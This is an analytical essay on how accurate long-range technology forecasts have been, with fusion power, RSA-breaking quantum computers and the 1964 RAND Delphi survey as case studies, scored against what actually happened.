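Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, gives the usual defence in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He argues that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of the time. Budgets rose with the oil price in the 1970s and collapsed when it fell.

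The United States did not carry out the 1976 fusion plan, so we can't say that the plan failed. *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists American spending year by year. Congress provided slightly more than the plan's Logic II funding path required in 1978 and 1979, but less from 1980 onward. In 1980 it passed an act recommending that the budget double within seven years, but it did not appropriate the money, and by 1987 the budget had fallen by 29% after inflation. Between 1978 and 1998 the United States spent about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars on magnetic fusion, 30% of the cost of Logic III. In 1998, when the demonstration reactor should have started up, the budget was about $105 million in 1978 dollars instead of the planned $654 million.

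But Japan and Europe were also funding fusion research. The Office of Technology Assessment gives their budgets for 1980 to 1986, and adding these to the American budget, corrected for American inflation, gives about $4.9 billion in 1978 dollars. Logic III required about $4.7 billion over the same seven years. The three programmes together, without the Soviet Union, therefore spent roughly what the planners had wanted from the United States alone. This comparison overstates how useful the money was, since the three programmes built similar large tokamaks instead of one machine after another, and the planners had expected foreign research to continue anyway. Still, physicists shared most of their results, and the world was much closer to the aggressive plan in those years than the American budget suggests.

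The parts of the plan that did get funding are a better test. The first big machine on the list was the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, only about a year and a half late. Its purpose was to reach breakeven with deuterium and tritium, but even with funding, the physics was harder than the planners had expected. The reactor first used that mixture in 1993, and its best Q was a little over a quarter.

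ITER is a much larger tokamak that 33 countries are building in France. When its members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2024 the project announced a new schedule in which research is due to start in 2034, again ten years away, though with a more complete machine. The members have mostly paid their contributions, and much of the delay came from faulty parts and the difficulty of coordinating so many suppliers.

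The funding defence is weaker still for Bhabha, Bishop and Rose, whose published forecasts set no budget as a condition. Anyone who forecasts when a technology will arrive has to forecast its funding too, as the people who expected astronauts on Mars in the 1980s found out. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no reactor project of its own, took funding into account in 1987. It expected that demonstrating a prototype commercial reactor would take at least three more decades of work, and it pointed out that the government's own schedule was impossible on existing budgets. Its forecast was right, though a lower limit is easier to get right than a date.

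### Forty-five quotations

People have joked for decades that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Gizmodo could not trace the saying's origin, but found one recollection from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years away and a 1986 panel that put it 25 or 30 years away. In *Fusion power’s future*, Turchi (2022), who has spent 60 years in the field, suggests that the predicted wait has instead matched the age of the research, with physicists expecting a reactor within a decade when the work was a decade old and within two decades when it was two decades old.

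Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that mention how far away fusion is. They concluded that scientists thought fusion was 19.3 years away three decades before the study, 28.3 years away two decades before, 27.8 years away one decade before, and 17.8 years away at the time of the study. They interpreted this as accelerating progress.

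Adding each wait to the year it was given shows when scientists expected fusion. Those asked around 1993 expected it in about 2012, those asked around 2003 in 2031, and those asked around 2013 and 2023 in 2041. The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by about 10 in the second, and not at all in the third. If forecasts are accurate, the wait should shorten by ten years every decade, as it did in the last one.

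That last decade depends heavily on the choice of curve. The four figures appear to be points on a parabola that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the forecasts for a first demonstration plant, and a parabola falls on one side of its peak as steeply as it rose on the other. When they fitted straight lines instead, the wait shortened by only 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither slope is statistically significant (p-values of 0.21 and 0.17), so the data are compatible with no shortening. In one sentence of the article, the steeper slope belongs to the demonstration plant, but in the table of results it belongs to the commercial plant. If extended, the lines reach a wait of zero in about 2105 for the first demonstration plant and 2100 for the first commercial one, although a demonstration plant should come first.

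Those p-values test whether the wait is shortening at all, but a more useful test of the forecasts is whether it is shortening by ten years a decade. The 95% range for demonstration plants, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 7 years of shortening per decade to 2 years of lengthening, which rules out ten years of shortening. The range for commercial plants just includes it.

Even this is probably more statistics than the data can support. More than ten of the 45 entries only repeat the joke. One is a book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which was counted as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues argue that a writer who quotes a number probably believes something like it, but this writer was arguing against it. Two other entries are the 2005 and 2012 editions of a single book. Both say that a plant could be supplying the grid "within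 30 years", so the predicted date is seven years later in the later edition.

The collection also starts nearly thirty years after Scylla, so it contains no forecasts from before the first partial demonstration and cannot show whether such a demonstration helped forecasting. Takeda co-founded a fusion company, which does not make the figures wrong but may influence his description of the trend as progress.

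### The dates on offer in late 2026

ITER's construction is going better than it was. In July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor chamber almost six months early, and that the last should go in about a year later. Europe has now finished its final section, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The 2024 schedule has ITER starting research in 2034 and using deuterium and tritium in 2039. But according to the introduction to a July interview, BFM.ru's *Анатолий Красильников, ИТЭР* (2026), the partners cannot guarantee a start even by 2035. ITER aims for a Q of 10 but will not generate electricity, which Europe plans to do with a later machine in the 2050s.

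Private companies promise much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and TAE Technologies all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s (Gibney, 2026, *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*). Commonwealth has published detailed calculations showing that its planned power station would make more electricity than it uses. Other researchers told Gibney that these predictions still need results from a working reactor. That is a reasonable request, because many of the field's earlier calculations have been wrong.

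There are reasons to think the companies could improve on the old record. Commonwealth uses new superconducting magnets that produce much stronger fields. In a tokamak, the fusion power from each cubic metre can rise with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives up to sixteen times the power and allows a much smaller machine. Smaller machines are quicker to build and replace. Turchi points out that engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. He says frequent, quick tests helped, but fusion machines have mostly been too large and expensive to test that way.

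Money is also less scarce. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, nuclear-news reports, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. Gibney puts the total for the past decade at almost $10 billion. However, the 1976 plan would cost roughly $60 billion in today's money, and several companies with different designs are sharing the $10 billion.

One of the early dates may already be slipping. Helion had agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In October, Worrall (2026) wrote in *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable* that the company had acknowledged a delay. He writes for a partisan blog and clearly welcomed the news. The other promises can be checked soon. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, a forecast made this year has a six-year horizon, and under the 30% rule it will be wrong if no fusion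 plant is supplying a grid by the end of 2033.

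## Quantum computers able to break encryption

Researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break the internet's encryption, whereas the criterion a fusion plant must meet has not changed since 1955. In 2019 the best estimate was 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 it was under one million, although nobody had built a machine of either size. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how fast engineers will improve the hardware and how far theorists will reduce the number of qubits needed.

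### A machine rather than a broken key

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Each public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds these primes can read the messages. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, showed that a quantum computer could find the primes quickly by looking for a repeating pattern. In the case of 15, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, then 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2048-bit key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

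A qubit can hold a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, but heat and stray fields easily disturb it. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) reports that the best machines of 2020 could apply about 1,000 operations before an error was likely. Breaking encryption with Shor's algorithm takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to combine many unreliable physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit, a method called quantum error correction.

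The target is a quantum computer that factors a 2048-bit RSA key. One success is enough, so the first working prototype would meet the target. The target has to specify a quantum computer because ordinary computers can break codes too. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit challenge number, and in 1994 about 600 volunteers factored it with ordinary computers and a better algorithm. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency disclosed that AI companies had found ways to affect existing encryption standards. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' view that AI might expose weaknesses before large quantum computers arrive. If somebody broke RSA that way, a forecast about "breaking RSA" would come true without any progress in quantum hardware.

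### The sceptics and the threshold theorem

Several leading physicists doubted that anyone could build such a machine. Rolf Landauer of IBM pointed out that an ordinary bit returns to 0 or 1 after a small disturbance, whereas small errors in a superposition build up. In 1995 the Canadian physicist William Unruh calculated that contact with the surroundings would limit how long a quantum calculation could run. A year later Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who experimented on single atoms and photons in Paris, wrote in *Physics Today* that they expected error correction to become exceedingly difficult beyond a few logic gates.

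Ordinary computers can protect data by copying it, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown superposition, and measuring one destroys it. In 1995 and 1996 Shor and the Oxford physicist Andrew Steane got round this by spreading one logical qubit over several physical ones and measuring only whether these agreed with one another, which reveals the error but not the data. The measurement also turns a small drift into either no error or a complete flip, which answers Landauer's objection that small drifts would accumulate.

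The checks can go wrong too, so it was not obvious that they would help. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in 1996 and 1997, shows that they do if the hardware is good enough. Suppose each physical operation fails with probability *p*, and a logical operation fails only if two of its parts fail together. The logical error rate is then about

*c* × *p*²

where *c* counts the pairs of failures that do damage. If *c* is 10,000 and *p* is 1 in 100,000, the logical error rate is 1 in a million. Encoding the logical qubits again in the same way gives 1 in 100 million, and a third round gives 1 in a trillion. But if *p* is 2 in 10,000, the first round makes it 4 in 10,000, and each further round makes things worse. The threshold is 1/*c*, in this case 1 in 10,000. Below it, engineers can make errors as rare as they like by adding qubits.

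Theorists proved this feasibility argument when the best quantum gates failed about one time in ten. Despite Landauer and Unruh's doubts, it showed that long calculations were possible, provided that errors are mostly independent and do not become more frequent as the machine grows. Only a device could confirm that those conditions hold. Haroche and Raimond had mainly argued that error correction would be very hard in practice, and for the next 25 years they were right. Theorists also raised the threshold. It is about 1% for the surface code, a later method in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a flat grid. That is a hundred times higher than the threshold in the example, and so easier to meet.

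### Four partial demonstrations

| Year | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Physicists in Boulder, Colorado, run a two-qubit logic gate on a trapped ion | More than one step |
| 2001 | IBM and Stanford researchers factor 15 with seven qubits | A method that works for large numbers |
| 2019 | Google's 53-qubit processor samples random numbers faster than a supercomputer | Error correction and a useful task |
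| 2024 | Google's 105-qubit Willow processor makes fewer errors as its code grows | Calculations with logical qubits |

The 2001 result was probably the least informative, although it sounds closest to the target. The qubits were atomic nuclei in a liquid, and their signal fades as their number grows. The researchers also used what they knew about the answer to simplify the circuit. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed how little such shortcuts prove by "factoring" a 20,000-bit number with coin tosses. The 2001 experiment resembled the Georgetown translation of 1954, whose designers chose the sentences and wrote the rules to suit them.

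In 2019 Google said that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years to do a sampling task that its quantum processor had completed. IBM estimated two and a half days, the figure that Sevilla and Riedel use. Either way, the processor had no error correction, so it could not have run Shor's algorithm on a large number.

In the Willow experiment, Google's researchers tested the threshold theorem directly by storing one logical qubit in surface codes of three sizes, known as distances 3, 5 and 7. Each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), a review of the field. The logical qubit stored information but did no calculations.

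Willow is a better choice than the 1995 gate as the first partial demonstration, for the same reason that Sputnik was the better choice in its case. Willow was the first device to show that the main obstacle could be overcome at the required error rates, though the machine was still smaller than required. Most of the forecasts below were made before Willow. There was hardly time to make any before the 1995 gate, because Shor had published his algorithm only a year earlier.

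### The roadmap and Mosca's one in seven

In 2002 an American agency that funded research for the intelligence services asked a panel of physicists for a roadmap, which they revised in 2004. The panel wanted researchers to correct errors repeatedly in one logical qubit by 2007, and to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using about 50 physical ones, by 2012. Researchers reached the first goal in about 2021. In 2023 a group from Harvard and the company QuEra ran algorithms on 48 logical qubits, but according to the review they detected errors and discarded the affected runs instead of correcting them. The temporal errors are therefore about +14 years for the first goal and at least +11 for the second. Like the cancer targets, these were goals for a funded programme, so calling them failed predictions would be harsh.

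In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the Canadian mathematician and cryptographer Michele Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can do it.

The absence of a machine so far is very weak evidence about Mosca's judgement. His own figures gave an 86% probability that there would be no machine yet, and a critic who gave a machine a 1% chance would have put that probability at 99%. Someone who found the two equally credible in 2015 should now favour the critic by only 54% to 46%. About 21 independent forecasts of this kind would all have to fail before the evidence favoured a chance of one in a hundred over one in seven by 20 to 1.

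The absence of a machine so far lowers the chance that Mosca's figures imply for 2031. He gave a probability of 6/7 to no machine by 2026 and 5/14 to one arriving between 2026 and 2031. Dividing the second by the first gives 42%, so someone who accepted his original figures and has learned nothing else since should lower their estimate for 2031 from 50% to 42%. If there is still no machine by the end of 2031, that will favour a forecaster who had put the chance near zero over Mosca by only two to one. A machine that arrived before then would be much stronger evidence against that forecaster.

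A government might also keep its machine secret, as Goddard did with his first rocket flight. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, recalled that in 2023 he had given a 50% chance of a secret machine by 2029 and a 50% chance of a public one by 2032. Because he forecast the two separately, others can score his public forecast.

### Asking the experts every year

Mosca and the physicist Marco Piani also run a survey, which the Global Risk Institute in Canada has published almost every year since 2019. They ask experts how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number within 24 hours by various dates. Mosca and Piani (2024) disclose in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that their company sells protection against quantum attacks. This gives them an interest in early dates, though the estimates are the experts' own.

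| Survey | Experts | Average chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | up to 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, and the latest figures come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Each expert picks a band, such as 30% to 70%, and each range runs from the average bottom of the bands to the average top, so it doesn't measure how much the experts disagree. Their disagreement is much wider, with six of the 26 experts in 2025 giving more than 70% and seven giving 5% or less.

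Ivezic (2026) warns in *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* that the jump in 2025 might be noise, because the survey had so few experts and such wide bands. If three of the 26 experts moved up from the 5–30% band to the next, the upper average would rise by nearly five points. That could explain some of the 15-point rise but probably not all of it. The experts mentioned both Willow and the smaller machine that theorists had described in 2025, so the survey cannot show how much the partial demonstration changed their minds.

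Over a longer period, the experts' dates have been fairly stable. Sevilla and Riedel report that half the experts surveyed in 2019 thought such a machine likely or highly likely by 2035. In 2025, half gave it about a 50% chance or better within ten years, or by about 2035. The wording of the questions differs, so the comparison is rough. Fusion researchers, by contrast, postponed their date by about 19 years in the decade after 1993.

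### Extending the hardware trend

Sevilla and Riedel did not rely on opinion. They extended two measured series, the record number of qubits in superconducting machines and the record low error rate, on data from 2007 to 2020. To combine the two, they calculated how many logical qubits each machine could support if its physical qubits were arranged in a surface code. At an error rate of 0.1%, their formula requires

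(4 × 15.5 + 1)² = 3,969

physical qubits for each logical one, because it allows only one logical error in 10¹⁸ operations. They took the number of logical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to be about 4,100, which at this error rate means 16 million physical qubits.

Their median date for the target was early 2050, with a 90% range from 2039 to 2058. They also gave less than a 5% chance that a machine would support a single logical qubit before 2026. That was right by their strict definition, under which a logical qubit requires almost 4,000 good qubits, while Willow has 105. If the milestone means the first convincing demonstration of error correction, it arrived in 2024, earlier than they expected.

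Sevilla and Riedel called their model optimistic. They used only record results, ignored the trade-off between the number and quality of qubits, and assumed that exponential progress would continue. But they also made the pessimistic assumption that the algorithm would keep needing 4,100 logical qubits in a surface code, which mattered more than they could have foreseen.

### How the machine shrank

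The estimate of 20 million qubits comes from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to a twentieth of that number under the same hardware assumptions, including an error rate of 0.1%. The calculation would take just under five days instead of eight hours.

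The largest saving began in 2024, when Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to run Shor's algorithm with fewer logical qubits than the key has bits. Researchers had widely assumed that a 2,048-bit key required at least 2,048 logical qubits, because the algorithm does arithmetic with numbers as long as the key. The new method works with remainders after division by many small primes, one prime at a time, and keeps only an approximation of the final result. This cut the number of logical qubits to a little over half the length of the key, but raised the number of the most resource-intensive operations from 3 billion to 2 trillion. Gidney reduced the number of these operations to 6.5 billion.

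He also stored idle qubits more densely. A logical qubit in use takes 1,352 physical qubits, but one in storage takes only 430. The whole machine adds up as follows:

- 1,280 stored logical qubits: 550,400 physical qubits
- 131 logical qubits ready for use: 177,112
- working space: 170,352

The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounded up to a million to be safe.

Gidney could see no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Within a year, other researchers changed those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a machine with fewer than 100,000 qubits that would take about a month. It uses a more compact error-correcting code, but each qubit has to connect to ten others, some of them far away on the chip. Google's researchers argue in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026)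 that such a device might be harder to build than a larger machine with simple connections. Gidney's statement was correct, but a reader who ignored its condition about hardware would have wrongly ruled out a reduction this large.

Here is what these reductions do to the 2050 date if the hardware trend stays exactly as Sevilla and Riedel estimated it in 2020. Their median path goes from one logical qubit in early 2030 to 4,100 in early 2050, so capacity doubles about every 20 months. Dividing each machine's physical qubits by 3,969 puts it on the same scale:

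| Estimate | Physical qubits | On their scale | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 5,040 | 2050 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1 million | 252 | 2043 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | 100,000 | 25 | 2037 |

The dates are rough, and the last one assumes that the extra connections have no drawbacks. But Gidney's paper alone makes the median date seven years earlier, without any change in the hardware. Someone who tracked only qubit counts and error rates would have missed this change.

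Nobody in 2020 could have predicted the particular trick with small primes, but the estimated number of qubits required had been falling for a long time. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the requirement at about a billion qubits in 2010. By 2019 it had fallen to 20 million, halving about every 19 months, slightly faster than the hardware was improving. If both trends had continued from 2019, they would have met in about 2034, sixteen years before the date projected from hardware alone. This calculation is crude, because the early estimates assumed different hardware and the requirement can't keep halving forever, but a forecaster in 2020 had the figures to make it. Bernstein warned in 2023 that ignoring advances in algorithms was a common mistake.

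The lowest estimates need the most caution. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) describe a machine with only 22,593 qubits. They work for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main types of error. This figure assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without that error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit can go only an hour without it, they estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The smaller machine would take more than three days and Gidney's nearly five, so neither would meet the 24-hour limit in the expert survey.

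*Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the AI model Claude had discovered a theoretical quantum attack on two of the codes meant to replace RSA. The attack does not make RSA easier to break, but it suggests that an AI system could find the next reduction in the resources needed to break RSA, and sooner than the past rate of reductions implies.

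### Hardware and opinion in late 2026

Most of the visible progress since 2019 has been in the algorithms. Google's best-known processor went from 53 qubits to 105, while the number required to break encryption fell from 20 million to one million or less. The qubits also became more reliable, which the qubit count doesn't measure.

IBM and the University of Chicago have run a 70-logical-qubit calculation that no ordinary computer can practically reproduce. According to *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the researchers used 76 physical qubits to detect errors and discarded the runs that had them. Rojas (2026) is therefore wrong to call the machine error-corrected in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*. Discarding runs works for a few thousand operations, but in a calculation with billions, almost every run would contain an error and have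 to be discarded.

The company Quantinuum has gone further with error correction itself. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports an error rate of about 0.005% per logical qubit for each round of correction on the company's 98-qubit Helios processor. In November, Hughes (2026) reported a record failure rate of 0.0005% for the same processor in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Gidney's design allows one error in 10¹⁵, so even the lower rate is about five billion times too high.

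Larger codes could help close that gap, because errors fall exponentially as the code grows. Willow's largest code had an error rate of about 0.14% per round. If each further step in code size cut errors by a factor of 2.14, reaching one in 10¹⁵ would take 37 more steps and some 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Modestly better physical qubits would greatly reduce that number. Gidney assumes qubits for which each step cuts errors about tenfold, and so needs only 1,352 per logical qubit.

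Expert opinion has mostly moved towards earlier dates. Ivezic's *Aaronson Warns* (2026) reports that in April the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has often criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing, said hardware experts now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029. By contrast, a member of an online cryptography forum offered a bet in a 2023 post titled *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050*.

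None of the main forecasts can be scored yet, but the 30% rule determines when each would count as right. The averages in the 2025 survey reach 50% between about 2036 and 2040, so the table uses the midpoint, 2038.

| Forecast | Median date | Right if the machine arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Mosca, 2015 | 2031 | 2027–2035 |
| Sevilla and Riedel, 2020 | 2050 | 2041–2059 |
| Bernstein, 2023, public machine | 2032 | 2030–2034 |
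| Expert survey, 2025 | 2038 | 2035–2041 |
| Hardware experts, 2026 | 2029 | 2029 |

Mosca's forecast and the extrapolation cannot both be right. If the machine arrives in the early 2030s, Mosca's estimate, made nine years before Willow, will have been more accurate than a careful statistical model. That would be one success for a forecast made without a convincing partial demonstration, but it would not show whether he was calibrated.

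## The 1964 RAND survey: one set of experts, many unbuilt technologies

Mosca and Piani ask experts about a single technology year after year. In 1963 and 1964, RAND instead asked one group of experts about more than a hundred possible developments, including automatic translation, fusion power and crewed flights to Mars. Everyone answered at about the same time and by the same method, so the survey allows a fairer comparison between technologies than forecasts made by different people in different decades.

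For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The others included Clarke and fellow science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, so the survey is not wholly independent of the dates Clarke gave the BBC in 1963. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

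### How a Delphi survey works

A Delphi survey polls experts in several rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own. The experts never meet, so a forceful speaker cannot sway the rest. According to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016), RAND had also studied how to combine tips from horse-racing experts. Anyone could check those tips within a day, but the 1964 panels' forecasts would take decades to check.

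In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each member divided 100% probability for each item among several periods, such as 1965 to 1968, and "never". Gordon and Helmer then calculated the year by which each member gave the item a 50% chance, and used the median of those years as the panel's date. In the third round, they told members where the panel broadly agreed and asked those who disagreed for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared the minority's reasons and asked again.

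*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* gives the median and the two quartiles of the years the experts named for each item. A quarter of the experts named a year before the lower quartile, and a quarter named a year after the upper quartile.

### The dates and what happened

The survey covers only three of the five famous cases, because its final list of 31 scientific breakthroughs does not include a cure for cancer and nobody had yet thought of a quantum computer. It also adds several other cases. The table gives the main items, with timing errors measured to 2026 for technologies that have not arrived.

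| Item | Median date (quartiles) | What existed in 1964 | Temporal error | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | Experimental relay satellites | +1 | right |
| Crewed Moon landing | 1968–1970 | People in orbit | −1 to +1 | right |
| Automatic translators | 1972 | Rough translations for specialists | −8 or +51 | wrong |
| Translators with correct grammar | 1978 | The same | +38 or more | wrong |
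| Permanent lunar base | by 1984 | People in orbit | at least +42 | wrong |
| Fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Brief fusion reactions | at least +40 | wrong |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | A program for one type of question | at least +33 | wrong |
| General immunization | 1994 (1983–2000) | Vaccines against single diseases | at least +32 | wrong |
| Crewed Mars landing | by 2000 | People in orbit | at least +26 | wrong |
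| Correcting some hereditary defects | 2000 (1990–2010) | An experiment on cultured cells | 0 | right |

The Moon landing has a range of dates because the space panel's list is in date order, and the landing falls between the satellite network and an item dated 1970. The dates for the lunar base and the Mars landing come from Gordon and Helmer's descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000.

Whether several of the forecasts came true depends on how their wording is read. Computers were already giving specialists the gist of Russian articles in 1964, so on the loosest reading the panel forecast something that already existed. If the translations had to be reliable, the technology arrived about 51 years late. The automation panel's version required correct grammar but did not mention meaning, and neural networks were writing grammatical translations by 2016. "Controlled thermo-nuclear power"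 could mean just a controlled reaction, but Gordon and Helmer expected it to be "a source of new energy" by 2000, which implies power stations.

General immunization is the vaguest item. According to the questionnaires, the majority expected it to be extensive, though not necessarily universal. No single treatment protects people against most bacteria and viruses. The forecast looks better if a long list of separate vaccines counts, but some of those vaccines already existed before 1964.

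The IQ item is much clearer. A machine would pass if it could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, so nobody has to decide whether it understands them. The item does not specify which test, or whether the machine may have seen the questions in training. But no general program could read and answer such a test before about 2023, so the forecast was at least 33 years too early.

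People who have looked back at the survey have judged it more favorably, mainly because they ignored the dates. Gordon lists automatic translation among the forecasts that were on target, and Bauman (2020), in the RAND article *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, also counts it as having come true. It did come true, but long after the forecast date of 1972.

### With and without a partial demonstration

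Most of the items in the table had at least a partial demonstration by 1964. Georgetown and IBM had shown machine translation ten years earlier, Scylla had produced fusion neutrons in 1958, and Gagarin had orbited the Earth. The IQ item is borderline, because Thomas Evans, a student at MIT, had written a program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, but somebody had to describe the drawings to it first. Despite these demonstrations, only the forecast dates for the satellite network and the Moon landing were right.

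The best long-range forecast was for a technology with a much weaker demonstration. In 1962 two biologists had reported using DNA to correct a chemical defect in human cells in a dish, but nobody had treated a patient or knew how to cut out and join individual genes. The science panel expected control over some hereditary defects to be feasible by 2000. In 2000 doctors in Paris reported that they had restored the immune systems of babies with an inherited disorder by adding a working gene to cells taken from their bone marrow after birth. A minority on the panel had argued that such treatment would come later or never, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo.

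This is only one success, and the item was fairly easy to satisfy because it required only that treatment be feasible for some defects, not that it be in general use. Under the 30% rule, any year from 1990 to 2010 would also have counted. Still, it shows that experts can sometimes give a useful date before there is an impressive prototype.

Many of the science panel's dates were poor, but it was better at putting developments in order. It gave 19 of its 31 items a median date of 2000 or earlier. Gordon counts 13 of these as successes and three as failures (fusion, general immunization and weather control), and does not mention the other three. The panel put the remaining 12 later, and none of them has clearly arrived. They include controlling gravity, using telepathy, and teaching people by recording information directly on their brains (median date 2600).

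### Programme timetables and the later space items

Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. Two items with a median date of 1970 show the difference a timetable made. The quartiles were 1970 and 1974 for astronauts inspecting satellites in orbit, and 1970 and 1983 for a simple and cheap contraceptive. NASA and the Air Force had plans with dates for the astronauts, whereas the spread of contraception depended on many companies, governments and couples.

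The Moon landing also had a funded programme, but the permanent lunar base and the Mars landing did not. The panel's dates for those two were too early, as were Clarke's for Mars. The panel also expected crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. Its members agreed that rocket fuel would be manufactured on the Moon but disagreed about when. Their median was 1990, with quartiles of 1980 and 2020, and nobody has done it yet.

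The population panel had a long series of measurements to work from but still forecast poorly. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Extending the growth rate of the time, roughly 2% a year, from 1963 would have given about 6.4 billion, a closer estimate than the panel's. The experts thought birth control would spread faster than it did.

### What the quartiles measure

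Across the survey's items with medians up to 2020, the distance between the quartiles was on average about equal to the distance from the present to the median date. The median was usually about a third of the way along the range. If the median is *x* years ahead, the quartiles are therefore about

(2/3) × *x* and (5/3) × *x*

years ahead. Gordon and Helmer's example is an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years after 1964. Two thirds of 36 is 24 and five thirds is 60, so the quartiles would be 1988 and 2024. Fusion fits the rule almost perfectly. For a median of 1986 the rule gives 1979 and 2001, and the panel's actual quartiles were 1980 and 2000.

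The quartiles for fusion, 1980 and 2000, measure only how much the experts disagreed, so they don't imply a 50% chance that fusion would arrive between those years. Suppose that every member of a panel gave fusion a 50% chance by 1986 but only a 60% chance by 2050. The quartiles would both be 1986, although every member was extremely unsure. Conversely, a panel of very confident people who disagreed with one another would produce a wide range.

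Three panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident of each event, which provides some evidence of the experts' own uncertainty. For events with median dates up to 2000, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, and usually between 1.6 and 2 times. At that typical ratio, a panel that gave fusion an even chance by 1986 would have been 90% confident of it by about 2004.

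This allows a rough test of calibration. Eighteen of the science panel's items had medians of 1994 or earlier, so their 90% dates should all have passed by about 2024, even if those dates were twice as far from 1964 as the medians. If the panel was well calibrated, about 16 of the 18 should have happened. Gordon counts 12 that have happened and three that have not, and leaves out the other three. If all three omitted items count as successes, a calibrated panel would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time, assuming the items are independent. If they all count as failures, the chance is below 1%. The test is generous to the panel, because anything that has happened by now counts as a success, even if it happened decades after its 90% date.

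### More agreement, but not more accuracy

On questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five eighths as wide as the original. The IQ item shows why this can mislead. It began as a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the automation panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with the IQ test and, in the last round, explained what they meant by "comprehends":

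| Round | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

The range shrank from 40 years to 16, and the median moved five years further from the truth. In the third round, a quarter of the panel had said 2025 or later, which was about right. By the fourth round, the upper quartile had fallen to 2000, so the final results showed less sign of the opinion that turned out to be correct.

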